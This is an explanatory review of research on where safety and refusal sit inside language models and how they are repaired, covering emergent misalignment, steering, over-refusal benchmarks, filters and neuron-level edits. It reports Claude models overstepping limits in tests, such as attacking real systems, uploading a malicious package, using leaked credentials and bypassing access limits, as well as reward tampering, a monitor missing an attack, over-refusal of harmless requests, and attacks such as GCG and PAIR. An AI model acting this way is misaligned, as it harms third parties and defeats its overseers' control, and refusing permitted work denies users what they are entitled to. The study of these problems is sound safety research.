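A model with weakened refusal still gives harmful answers only when someone asks for something harmful, but some narrow fine-tuning makes a model give them in response to harmless questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user was not told about. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with practically none from the original model. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave unsolicited dangerous advice.

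The flawed code alone was not enough to cause the broad effect, which did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for similar insecure code for a security class. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, in this case that it harms its users without telling them. The effect also differs from a jailbreak, because the model still refused many harmful requests that a model trained to comply would have answered.

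*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning that made it misaligned, and found several features that had become more active. The most important one normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Boosting it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them. Training the misaligned models further on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

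In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in Qwen2.5 14B. They produced the effect with only nine rank-one LoRA adapters, each of which adds a single direction to the residual stream. Some of the nine contributed to bad behaviour in general and others mainly to bad advice on the training topic. They also computed a misalignment direction from the activations of one fine-tuned model. Removing this direction from other fine-tuned versions, including some trained on different data, stopped much of their misbehaviour too.

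Together, these studies suggest why narrow data can have such a broad effect. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and argument already represents malicious speakers. Strengthening that representation makes flawed code more likely, and it may take a smaller change to the weights than learning to be malicious only in code. The pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues also suggest that the spread has a shared mechanism. The fine-tuned versions agree with one another more closely than searches for a refusal region have, but they agree on a direction, not on the weights that write to it. They also all descend from the same original model, so one would expect them to share its representations.

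### Why training the whole model is imprecise

The general difficulty, as Barez and colleagues write, is that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." For instance, two sets of weights have the same loss in supervised fine-tuning if they give the desired answers the same probability, no matter how differently they behave on everything else.

The hospital's painkiller problem shows how much this can leave open. A hypothetical model refuses whenever the score $aw + bh - c$ is above zero, where $w$ is 1 if the request mentions a dangerous dose, $h$ is 1 if it shows an intention to hurt someone, and $c$ is a general reluctance to refuse. At first, $a = 2$, $b = 2$ and $c = 1$. Besides the nurses and the poisoner, there is a third person, who wants to hurt a relative but mentions no drug. Nobody thought to include that request in the training data.

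| Version | Nurses ($w=1$, $h=0$) | Poisoner ($w=1$, $h=1$) | Third person ($w=0$, $h=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, refuses | 3, refuses | 1, refuses |
| Lower $a$ to 0.5 | −0.5, answers | 1.5, refuses | 1, refuses |
| Raise $c$ to 2.5 | −0.5, answers | 1.5, refuses | −0.5, answers |
| Gradient descent on the nurses' question | −0.5, answers | 1.5, refuses | 0.25, refuses |

All three repairs give the same scores on the two requests the developer checks, so any objective computed from those scores rates them equally. The first repair corrects the mistake, and the second makes the model less willing to refuse anyone. Gradient descent, which moves each number in proportion to its effect on the nurses' score, changes $a$ and $c$ equally and lands halfway between these two repairs. The model then still refuses the third person, but with only a quarter of its former margin, which the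 next round of harmless fine-tuning could remove. The developer could rule out the bad repair by adding the third request to the training data, but somebody would first have to think of that request.

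## Safety measures in use: side effects and blind spots

In the toy model of the hospital's problem, three requests were enough to show what each repair would break. Developers can't list in advance every request that real users will send, so they learn about side effects from benchmarks, complaints and incidents.

### Measuring coarseness

A safety measure is coarse if it changes a lot of behaviour outside its target. For measures meant to increase refusals of harmful requests, a simple way to put a number on this is

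$$C = \frac{\text{rise in refusals of harmless requests}}{\text{rise in refusals of harmful requests}}$$

with both rises in percentage points. If a filter adds 30 points to refusals of harmful requests and 3 points to refusals of harmless ones, $C$ is 0.1. If a measure just makes the model more reluctant to answer anybody, $C$ is about 1.

$C$ depends on which harmless requests are in the test. Questions about killing a Python process will give a higher $C$ than questions about the weather. $C$ is also unstable when a model already refuses nearly every harmful request, because the denominator is then close to zero. Because it counts only refusals, $C$ doesn't show whether a safety measure makes the model's answers worse, so researchers also have to test the model's ordinary abilities.

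### Refusing harmless requests

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first benchmark for over-refusal. Its 250 safe prompts, in ten categories, contain words or phrasing that resemble unsafe requests. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. In its tests of 32 models from eight families, the models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests. This correlation suggests that the usual training methods increase refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, but it doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable.

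More recent results vary widely between models. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in their target. In one set, the requests are for a protein that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents. In May 2026, they gave all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each. Refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused the most. To reach an overall rate that high, Kimi must have refused more than 80% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, even if it refused every request in the two riskier groups.

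A low refusal rate is an equally poor sign of good judgement. The researchers also wrote 15 requests that any well-calibrated model should refuse. Seven models, including Kimi, GPT-5.5 and four versions of Claude, refused them every time. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused once in 75 attempts.

Weidener and colleagues separate judgement from general reluctance by subtracting the refusal rate on the harmless requests from the rate on the riskiest ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, though it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. However, the score counts every refusal in the riskiest group as correct, even though these requests kept a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could help detect or neutralise it. A model with a high score therefore distinguishes dangerous organisms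 from human proteins, but it may still refuse people it should help.

Half of the 18 frontier models also often hedged or left out important parts when answering the riskiest requests. Refusal rates don't count these partial answers. A partial answer may be better than none for a person reading it. In an automated laboratory workflow, an outright refusal at any step stops the whole process.

Over-refusal also depends on the subject. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on questions about military law and found few refusals, with rates of 1.7% for Qwen 3 Next 80B and 1.1% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The refused questions tended to concern serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees. In an earlier test that Weidener and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model attempted them all. The hospital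 could not use a model's average over-refusal rate to predict how the model would treat questions about painkillers.

### What stronger refusal costs in ordinary ability

A safety measure can also make a model worse at tasks it never refuses. The effect of safety training on performance is hard to isolate, because a developer's finished model differs from its base model in much more than safety. When researchers have added a little safety training to a finished model, the loss has sometimes been small. Llama 2, for example, did only slightly worse on ordinary instructions after Qi, Panda and colleagues taught it to recover from harmful openings to its responses.

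Steering a model's internal features towards refusal has had far larger side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They then had the model refuse one request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers amplified candidates from this group one at a time on 250 other prompts and chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe requests. They then held that feature at a fixed value, 10 or 12, while the model answered.

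They compared this with a system prompt advising the model to consider safety before answering, and with attention steering, which makes 64 attention heads attend more to that prompt. The refusal rates in the table come from WildGuard, a benchmark that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless ones written in a similar style. The last column is the coarseness ratio $C$, calculated from these rates.

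| Phi-3 Mini with | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge | School mathematics | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% | |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% | 1.1 |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% | 1.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 1.1 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 1.7 |

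All four interventions added at least as many refusals of harmless requests as of harmful ones. Holding the feature at 12 also removed three quarters of the model's margin over random guessing on the four-option general-knowledge test. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the test answers, so the loss came from wrong answers. The steered model chose option C far more often than any other.

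The system prompt hardly affected either ability. It also did best against Crescendo, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. The attack's average success rate fell from 55.9% to 29.4% with the system prompt and to 32.6% with the feature held at 12. But the system prompt made the model refuse 55% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 22%.

The arithmetic of steering helps explain the damage. O'Brien and colleagues add back whatever part of the activation the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so holding feature $j$ at a value $c$ amounts to

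$$x' = x + (c - z_j)\,d_j$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's normal strength and $d_j$ its direction. On a sum about apples, where the feature is normally silent, $z_j$ is 0 and every token receives the full push $c\,d_j$. A feature that is active only in particular texts is useful for detecting refusals, but holding it at a fixed value removes that selectivity. Later layers then have to work with a signal that they seldom received during training.

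In a control experiment, the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy, and in some tests ability fell even further than with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore seem to come more from this way of steering than from any special link between safety and ability.

Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, with a lower $C$ of 0.4. Refusals of harmful WildGuard requests rose by 20 points and those of harmless ones by 9, but accuracy in mathematics still fell from 78.9% to 60.7%. (The paper gives the same figure, 60.65%, for the steered model's refusals of safe XSTest prompts, which looks like a copying error.) Joad and colleagues' later experiments, which amplified ten features at once in other models, also increased refusals of both kinds. O'Brien and colleagues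 suggest that a larger autoencoder might offer more specific features. They also propose steering only when a separate classifier judges a prompt suspicious. That would leave most ordinary requests unaffected, but the precision would come from the classifier.

### Filters outside the model

Developers already use such classifiers without steering. An input classifier checks the request and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that run in real time on inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity such as developing malware.

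The main advantage of a filter is that the developer doesn't need to know how the model works inside. A team can train a filter on examples of what to block, measure its errors separately and replace it without changing the model's weights. A filter can therefore lower the model's score in mathematics only by blocking mathematics questions. A jailbreak also has to get past both the model's own refusal and the filter.

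Filters require extra computing power. A transformer's computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters it uses, so a filter a tenth of the model's size that reads every token once adds roughly 10%. A probe on the model's own activations would add much less, but the filter would then depend on the model's internals again. However, the probes that Cao and colleagues applied at the end of each request kept working after fine-tuning.

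Wrong refusals can be a bigger problem, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 95 of them but also blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 53 for every harmful one it catches. One remedy is to limit the filter to a few subjects. *Claude 4 You*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that the measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons should not cause refusals "except on a very narrow set of topics."

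A topic that is narrow for most users can be a specialist's whole job, as biology is for a protein designer. Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Claude models than for the others, after allowing for the type of task and the level of risk. The plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78, because the test included only four Claude models. The researchers attribute the difference to the service through which people reach the models rather than to the models' weights.

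Part of their evidence is that the researchers labelled 99.8% of the Claude refusals as citing safety policy. This figure is less informative because they automatically gave that label to any response blocked by a content filter on Amazon's cloud service. The 15 requests that every model should refuse provide better evidence, since all the Claude refusals of those requests came back marked as filtered content. Changing the system prompt also moved the refusal rates of the two Claude models tested by at most 6.7 points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three other companies' models. An external filter could explain this stability, though a model that already refuses most prompts has less room to vary.

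If that reading is right, searching Claude's weights for the cause of these refusals would be a waste of time. The hospital's developer should first check whether the refusal comes from the model or from a filter. If a filter is blocking the painkiller question, an exception for hospital accounts might solve the problem without changing the model. If the model itself refuses, adjusting the filter won't help, because all a filter can do is block answers.

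A developer can also hold a model back while it works on safeguards. In November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing down enough to develop AI safely, and described first steps taken by Anthropic, the company he leads. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

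The main objection to relying on filters is that they don't change the model's own tendencies. Anthropic considers containment and monitoring critical for catching dangerous actions, but accepts that they do not address why a model took them. The tendencies matter whenever the filter is missing, such as when somebody downloads an open model or a developer turns the filter off to test what a model can do. Filters can also make mistakes. In one case, a monitor that read a model's written reasoning would have missed an attack on real computers, because the reasoning led it to treat the computers as simulated.

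### Agents and the limits of refusal studies

That attack was one of four incidents that Anthropic examined in an assessment published in September 2026. Claude models had to find a piece of hidden data on a fictional network as part of cybersecurity exercises. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without their cyber filters.

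In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

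Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5, again with its cyber filters off, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its web tool. The company says the known cases had minimal effect on the outside world. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

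None of the searches for safety weights described so far tested this kind of conduct. Nearly all measured whether a model refuses a harmful request or writes a harmful answer, and most used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the cybersecurity exercises, the request was legitimate. The harm depended on facts such as whether a server was real and whether the model had permission to attack it, and it emerged during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. A model could refuse every prompt in AdvBench and still behave badly in such a run.

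Refusal and an agent's decision to stop might share some components, but testing this would need its own experiment. A researcher could compare activations at the same step of a run with and without evidence that the target is real, as earlier studies did with harmful and harmless prompts. Anthropic has done the behavioural part of this experiment by restarting runs partway through with altered evidence. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stronger signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. A model can also recognise harm and still go ahead in some jailbreaks, though nobody has shown that the cause inside the model is the same.

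A chatbot can always end a conversation by refusing, but an agent's inclination to stop may not be enough, because its environment must also let it stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Training offers another reason to doubt that refusal is the main issue. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had misbehaved less before this training. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to the real incidents, but does not consider them the only cause. If it is right, some of the weights behind this conduct may come from training on how to finish tasks, and searches based on refusals would be unlikely to find them.

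### What interpretability has added to safety assessments

Developers can study their own largest models in ways that outside researchers can't, so we might expect their safety assessments to make good use of interpretability. They publish many of these assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. The September 2026 assessment shows more clearly how much interpretability contributed in a serious case.

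Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it really believed this. In July, the company had largely accepted such statements. By September, it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as simulated. Most of the evidence for this was behavioural. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the results of single actions without the preceding context. The model also acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that nobody outside would see its answer.

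The analysis of activations added less. It "weakly suggested" that in some cases the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. In another incident, it weakly suggested that an internal research model had rationalised the evidence in order to continue. Activation analysis is useful as a second source because a model's written reasoning can leave things out. But it does not identify which weights produced the bias, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the training either.

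The company's remedies were therefore broad. It added monitors that can block actions before they happen, hardened its test environments, repaired or removed flawed training environments, and wrote new tests for the behaviour. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the company had kept separate. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

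These findings are mostly Anthropic's own. The company has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation. It also acknowledges that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Interpretability helped Anthropic, which had full access to the model's weights, question an explanation after the event, but it did not identify a part of the model to repair.

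## Trials of repairs confined to a few parameters

Researchers working with open models have tried much narrower repairs than Anthropic's. They rank weights or neurons by their importance to safety, then either change only the highest-ranked ones or protect those and change others.

A correction of 400,000 numbers takes up less than one megabyte at two bytes per number, while a full copy of a model with 7.6 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes. A developer who keeps the correction as a separate file can subtract it if it causes trouble, and can list exactly which weights it changed. The model's other abilities should also suffer less, because most of the weights behind them stay the same. Small repairs reduce computation more modestly, because each training step still has to run the whole model and carry derivatives back through it. During training, they mainly reduce the memory needed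 for the optimiser, which usually keeps two extra numbers for every weight it trains.

### Training the highest-ranked 1%

Qi and colleagues built two repairs on their ESI scores. The first, Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET), teaches refusal to a model that has had no explicit safety training. It trains the 1% of weights with the highest scores on harmful requests paired with refusals, and freezes everything else. Training lasts only 100 steps of eight examples each. These are the results for the base version of Llama 3 8B, with refusals that include written-out reasoning:

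| Weights trained | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 62.5% |
| Random 1% | 34.8% | 55.6% |
| LoRA | 26.9% | 43.8% |
| Safety neurons, 1% | 25.9% | 42.6% |
| Top 1% by ESI (SET) | 7.4% | 19.1% |
| All | 5.9% | 17.6% |

SET came within 1.6 percentage points of training every weight, both here and on two Qwen2.5 models, and also with a second training set of plain refusals. The random row shows that the choice of weights mattered a great deal. (For plain refusals, the paper gives two HarmBench figures for SET on Llama 3, 5.2% and 9.1%, but the random figure is above 30% either way.)

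The evidence on side effects is weaker. Scores in mathematics, general knowledge and coding stayed close to the original model's after SET, while training all the weights lowered them. But Qi and colleagues measured these abilities on instruction-tuned models and the safety gains on base models, so no single model has both results. They also did not test for over-refusal. The set of plain refusals contains only harmful requests, so a model could fit it perfectly by refusing every request. The mathematics scores rule out refusal on that scale, but a model could score well and still refuse legitimate questions from nurses.

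### Why a successful repair does not locate safety

The base models had never been through safety training, so the scores could hardly reflect where such training had put refusal. SET's success shows only that the top-ranked weights are a good place to install it.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the two can come apart. If the optimiser moves every weight it trains by about the same small distance $\eta$ in the helpful direction, safety improves by roughly

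$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_{i \in A} |g_i|$$

where $A$ is the set of trained weights and $g_i$ is the derivative of safety with respect to weight $i$. Suppose a model has 100 weights, one with a derivative of 50 and 99 with a derivative of 1. Training the steep weight gains $50\eta$, while training one weight chosen at random gains only $1.49\eta$ on average. But training the 99 others together gains $99\eta$, almost twice as much as the steep weight alone. Repairs at the top of such a list work quickly because the ranking is largely a ranking of how quickly each weight works. The rest of the model may still be able to do the same job.

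A repair can also work by changing a different parameter from the one that was damaged. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request when the product $ab$ is above 1, where $a$ is the strength of an early weight that detects danger and $b$ is the strength of a late weight that starts a refusal. At first $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. Fine-tuning then cuts $a$ to 0.5, and the model complies. Training only $b$ until it reaches 4 brings the product back to 2 and restores the refusal, even though fine-tuning had not changed $b$.

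Hase, Bansal and colleagues found a gap of this kind in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), in work on facts rather than safety. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the input about a subject, restores the activations of one layer at a time, and checks whether the right answer comes back. The layers where this works are supposedly where the model stores the fact. The researchers then edited the same facts in various layers. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed, and the choice of layer alone was a far better predictor.

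The SET experiment allows a rough version of this comparison for safety. The "safety neurons" in the table were found by switching neurons off, and training them worked only slightly better than LoRA, which involves no search for safety-related parameters. Training the weights selected by ESI, which estimates how changing a weight affects safety, worked much better. This fits the 2023 result, because the parts whose removal damages a behaviour need not be the parts whose training improves it. The test isn't clean, because the safety-neuron method selects whole rows and columns while ESI selects single weights.

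### Training selected neurons

Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the safety neurons in that table, had already used them for a repair called SN-Tune, which trains only those neurons. In their own tests, SN-Tune lowered the average harmfulness score of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B from 65.5 to 2.0, but it has performed much less well in other researchers' tests.

One of the later comparisons comes from Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*. Their method trains neurons in the MLPs. In each layer they fit a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and they keep the neurons to which the probe gives unusually large positive weights. They then group the neurons that respond to similar prompts, and learn one correction for each group:

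$$w'_i = w_i + u_{c(i)}$$

where $w_i$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$, and $u_{c(i)}$ is the correction shared by its group. Sharing keeps the repair very small. The training data are 10,000 harmful requests with refusals and 10,000 harmless reasoning questions with answers. After training, the corrections are added to the original weights, so the repaired model runs at the same speed as before.

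Behrouzi and colleagues tested ten text models on 1,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, after training only on plainly worded requests from the same collection. They scored the answers with two different safety classifiers:

| Repair | Numbers trained, average | ASR, judged by Qwen3Guard | ASR, judged by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| SN-Tune | 116 million | 50.4% | 11.2% |
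| LoRA, rank one | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| All weights | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 3.2% |

SN-Tune made the models less safe than before according to one judge, and safer according to the other. NeST did well with both, but its lead over LoRA, which uses no information about where safety sits, shrank from 6.5 points with one judge to half a point with the other. On this evidence, the main benefit of choosing neurons is a repair about a tenth of the size, and the gain in safety is less certain. Behrouzi and colleagues varied the threshold for choosing neurons and the way of grouping them, but these tests did not include a comparison with an equal number of random neurons, which would isolate the effect of the choice.

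The repairs reduced the models' average accuracy from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on general knowledge, but by less than a point in mathematics. The repaired models refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, but those prompts came from the same collection as the harmless half of the training data, and reasoning questions of that kind seldom sound dangerous. Behrouzi and colleagues also argue that the benchmark scores would have dropped if the models refused too much. That is true of refusing science questions, but the benchmarks contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about the largest safe dose of a drug.

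The neurons the probe selects depend partly on chance. When the researchers changed only the random seed, the lists of neurons overlapped by 77% on average. When they changed the collection of harmful prompts, the overlap was 90%. These overlaps are much higher than in most searches for safety regions, but the harmless prompts were the same each time, and overlap tends to be higher between two lists than among ten.

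The most practical result is a repair for models that other people have already fine-tuned. Ten public variants of the same models, trained for purposes such as medical advice, finance and Korean, had an average attack success rate of 53.8%. The team retrained the groups of neurons already chosen in the original models, and the rate fell to 0.8%. They did not report how well the repaired variants still give medical advice or write Korean.

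### Turning up the parts that refuse

Other repairs need no training. Chu and colleagues multiply weights by a constant. They double the output matrices of the 3% of attention heads that react most to harmful words and of the 3% that contribute most to the refusal direction. In some models they also multiply the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5.

Unlike most work of this kind, their study includes an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the repair and targets the repaired model. The attack, GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to each harmful request. The table gives the ASR with strings optimised against the original model and with new strings optimised against the repaired one. The last column gives the share of borderline but harmless OR-Bench requests that each model refuses before and after the repair.

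| Model | ASR, original | ASR, edited, old strings | ASR, edited, new strings | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 1% | 2% | 38.8% → 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47% | 5% | 13% | 69.4% → 64.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 13% | 38% | 31.6% → 48.3% |
| Guanaco 7B | 90% | 55% | 82% | 19.7% → 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% | 11% | 30% | 18.8% → 28.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47% | 0% | 11% | 26.1% → 35.9% |

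The edit still helped every model against the new strings, but the average attack success rate was 29%, compared with 14% for the old strings. Testing only the old strings would have overstated the benefit of the repair, especially for Mistral and Guanaco. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until it works, the edited Qwen3 model gave harmful answers in 6% of cases, the edited Qwen2.5 in 80% and the edited Guanaco in 94%.

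After the edit, refusals of harmless requests rose by between 6 and 17 points in five of the six models. Chu and colleagues call these changes marginal and say the edit sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless, but the increases suggest a blunter effect. Dividing the rise in these refusals by the fall in ASR under the new strings gives a rough version of the coarseness ratio: about 0.3 for Llama 3, 0.6 for Mistral and 0.8 for Guanaco. General accuracy fell by an average of only 1.7 points across four benchmarks, but some losses were larger, such as Qwen2.5's fall from 79.2% to 71.6% on questions about everyday physics.

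The constants also have to be chosen carefully. When only the heads were edited, doubling both groups in Llama 3 left 99% of its answers to GCG prompts safe, but quadrupling both left only 8% safe. Large constants evidently break something that refusal needs, because a stronger edit would produce more refusals if the heads simply controlled how much the model refuses. The safe range differs between models, so a developer would have to find it for each one.

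Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, hold neurons at a fixed value instead. They look for neurons that are more active on harmful prompts than on ordinary instructions, and discard those that are also active on exam questions. The second step uses the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\mu_u - \mu_s}{\mu_h - \mu_s}$$

where $\mu_h$, $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are a neuron's average activations on harmful prompts, ordinary instructions and exam questions. A neuron with averages of 5, 1 and 2 has a ratio of 0.25 and stays on the list. If its average on exam questions were 4, the ratio would be 0.75, and the neuron would go, because the limit is 0.5. From those left, the method takes the 2,500 that best separate harmful from ordinary prompts, about 0.2% of the total in Qwen2.5 7B. It then fixes each at its harmful average, so that later layers receive the signal they would normally get from a dangerous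 request.

Zhao, Li and colleagues call these neurons "statistically certified", meaning that a standard correction for multiple tests limits to 5% the expected share of chosen neurons whose activity does not really differ between the two kinds of prompt. This certifies less than the phrase suggests, because a neuron that responds to words about crime would pass the test whether or not the model uses it to refuse. They also observe that almost every neuron differs between the two kinds of prompt, so the test excludes very few neurons and the selection depends mostly on the ranking.

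A developer can apply the clamp in two ways. The permanent version sets the neuron's incoming weights to zero and its bias, a constant added to its input, to the harmful average. No prompt can then change the neuron's value, so the model receives the same danger signal even when someone asks for a soup recipe. In the other version, a small classifier reads the chosen neurons and switches the clamp on only for suspicious requests. This protects ordinary users from the false signal, but an attacker who gets past the classifier reaches the unrepaired model.

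Across four models and four attacks, the average ASR was at most 2.0%, compared with 2.2% to 4.9% for three rival methods that also edit or block parts of the network. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell by between 0.5% and 5.3%. If the permanent clamp leaves most conversations intact, its signal must be too weak to cause a refusal alone, and must cause one only when a request already looks somewhat dangerous. The nurses' question is such a request, and a conversation benchmark is a poor test of how the model handles it. The researchers generated attack prompts for each target model with each attack's standard method, but did not make clear whether the clamp was on at the time.

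### Does freezing protect refusal?

The same rankings can be used in reverse, to protect refusal while a developer trains the model for something else. Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), the second repair by Qi and colleagues, aims to do this by training only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores. The team used SPA to teach three instruction-tuned models to classify news, answer medical questions and solve school mathematics problems, in runs of about 1,000 steps.

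After SPA, the HarmBench ASR was 0.1 to 1.1 points higher and the WildJailbreak ASR 1.7 to 2.0 points higher. The abstract's claim that safety fell by no more than 1% is therefore nearly right for HarmBench but wrong for WildJailbreak. Still, training a random 10% of the weights raised the two rates far more, by roughly 9 to 11 and 15 to 18 points. The models learned their new tasks about equally well either way. Llama 3 8B, for instance, went from 71.1% to 78.0% in mathematics with SPA, and to 77.8% with random weights. Evidently, training some weights can teach a model these tasks with little effect on refusal.

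SPA does not show that protecting a small safety region is enough, because it leaves 90% of the weights untouched. Its test tasks also made safety easier to preserve. Cao and colleagues found that mathematics and medical questions rarely weaken refusal, while everyday instructions such as those in Alpaca often do, and SPA has not yet been tested on that kind of data.

Wei and colleagues had tried freezing in 2024, with discouraging results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on a few Alpaca examples while holding the top-ranked safety weights fixed:

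| Share of weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped against the mildest training but hardly at all against the rest. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the old safety mechanism. In the simpler 100-weight example, freezing the steep weight similarly removes only a third of the total effect that training can have, and the other 99 weights can do the rest of the damage if they move far enough.

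Others have reported that freezing works. Zhao and colleagues freeze the safety neurons they identified, except those that also matter for general language, and Shen Li and others freeze a block of whole layers. Li and Kim (2024) make the fullest case for freezing in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They hypothesise that safety training teaches a capable model little more than whether to fulfil or refuse a request, along with a few stock ways of refusing. If so, this behaviour should need only a few parts of the network.

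To find those parts, Li and Kim rank neurons and channels by how much more their activity varies on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. They class 1.3% of the units in Llama 2 7B chat as critical to safety alone, about 13% as critical to utility alone and 15% as redundant. The remaining 70%, which they call complex units, serve both purposes. Deleting the 1.3% raised the ASR without a system prompt from 18% to 84%, but the 70% figure fits poorly with the hypothesis, because most of the units that refusal uses appear to serve utility too.

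They then fine-tuned two models on Alpaca or Dolly. They froze either the safety-critical units and the top complex units (about 7% of the Llama 2 model), or the safety-critical units and all the complex ones. In the Llama 3 runs, they also froze the first 12 blocks to save computation. The figures are for HEx-PHI prompts, with Llama Guard as the judge:

| Model and training data | ASR before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Some complex units frozen | All complex units frozen |
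|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 5.8% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |

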